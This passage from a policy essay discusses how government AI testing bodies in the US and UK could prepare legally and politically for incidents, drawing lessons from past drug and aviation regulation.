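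The American government, by contrast, had no plans as of August to reveal how it would vet AI models, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). A month later ARI (2026), an advocacy group, published a coalition's letter urging Trump to release the framework. Testers who follow secret rules will find it hard to prove that they treated every company alike.

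Officials should also work out, before an incident, exactly which powers they lack. The rule on new drugs was not in any bill before the elixir deaths, and its authors had to write it within weeks. For AI, a draft should settle at least these points:

- which models the law covers, and when a modified model counts as a new one
- whether developers must give testers access during training as well as before release
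- how quickly they must report an incident
- whether a model may go on sale if the testers miss their deadline
- who hears a company's appeal

The deadline question is easy to overlook, but it was one of the main differences between the 1938 and 1962 drug laws. American officials may not spend public money to lobby Congress, but they can describe gaps in the law and answer legislators' technical questions. British officials can draft clauses for ministers.

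A testing body needs allies with different interests. Companies are useful allies. Aircraft makers' support helped produce a strong law in 1926, and OpenAI now backs compulsory audits. But a body that only companies support will look like their representative. Others with a stake in good testing include hospitals and power companies that fear cyberattacks, insurers, and the campaigners who signed the letter to Trump. States may be the most useful allies in the next few years. Illinois now requires audits and California will have to decide which auditors are competent, so both need reliable tests. Lau and colleagues think states may move faster than Congress, and Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November. The American centre could offer these states its methods without new legal power, if the White House allowed it.

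Independence is the hardest to arrange, since the developers control access to the models and politicians control the budget. A testing body could gain some independence from developers by testing only under written agreements that let it publish its conclusions without the company's approval, after a fixed period for correcting errors. It would lose some access, but the public learns little about a model from a body that accepts any condition. Protection from politicians is mostly up to legislators, who could fix the director's term and fund the body for several years at a time.

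The accord also creates a need for someone to check whether the auditors whom companies hire are competent, a role that would suit a government tester. Kupor has suggested that officials should be able to verify the auditors' findings. Doing so would give the American centre something close to an enforcement record without a licensing law.

A testing body should prepare for an incident that involves a model it has already examined. AISI has tested more than 30 models, so an incident is quite likely to involve one of them. If the body records at the time what it tested, what access it lacked and what it warned about, it can later show whether it missed the danger or never had the chance to find it. Without that record, legislators may treat it like a regulator that let a dangerous product through. Canada's drug agency was in that position in 1963 and survived, but its government could copy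 a law that the United States had just passed.
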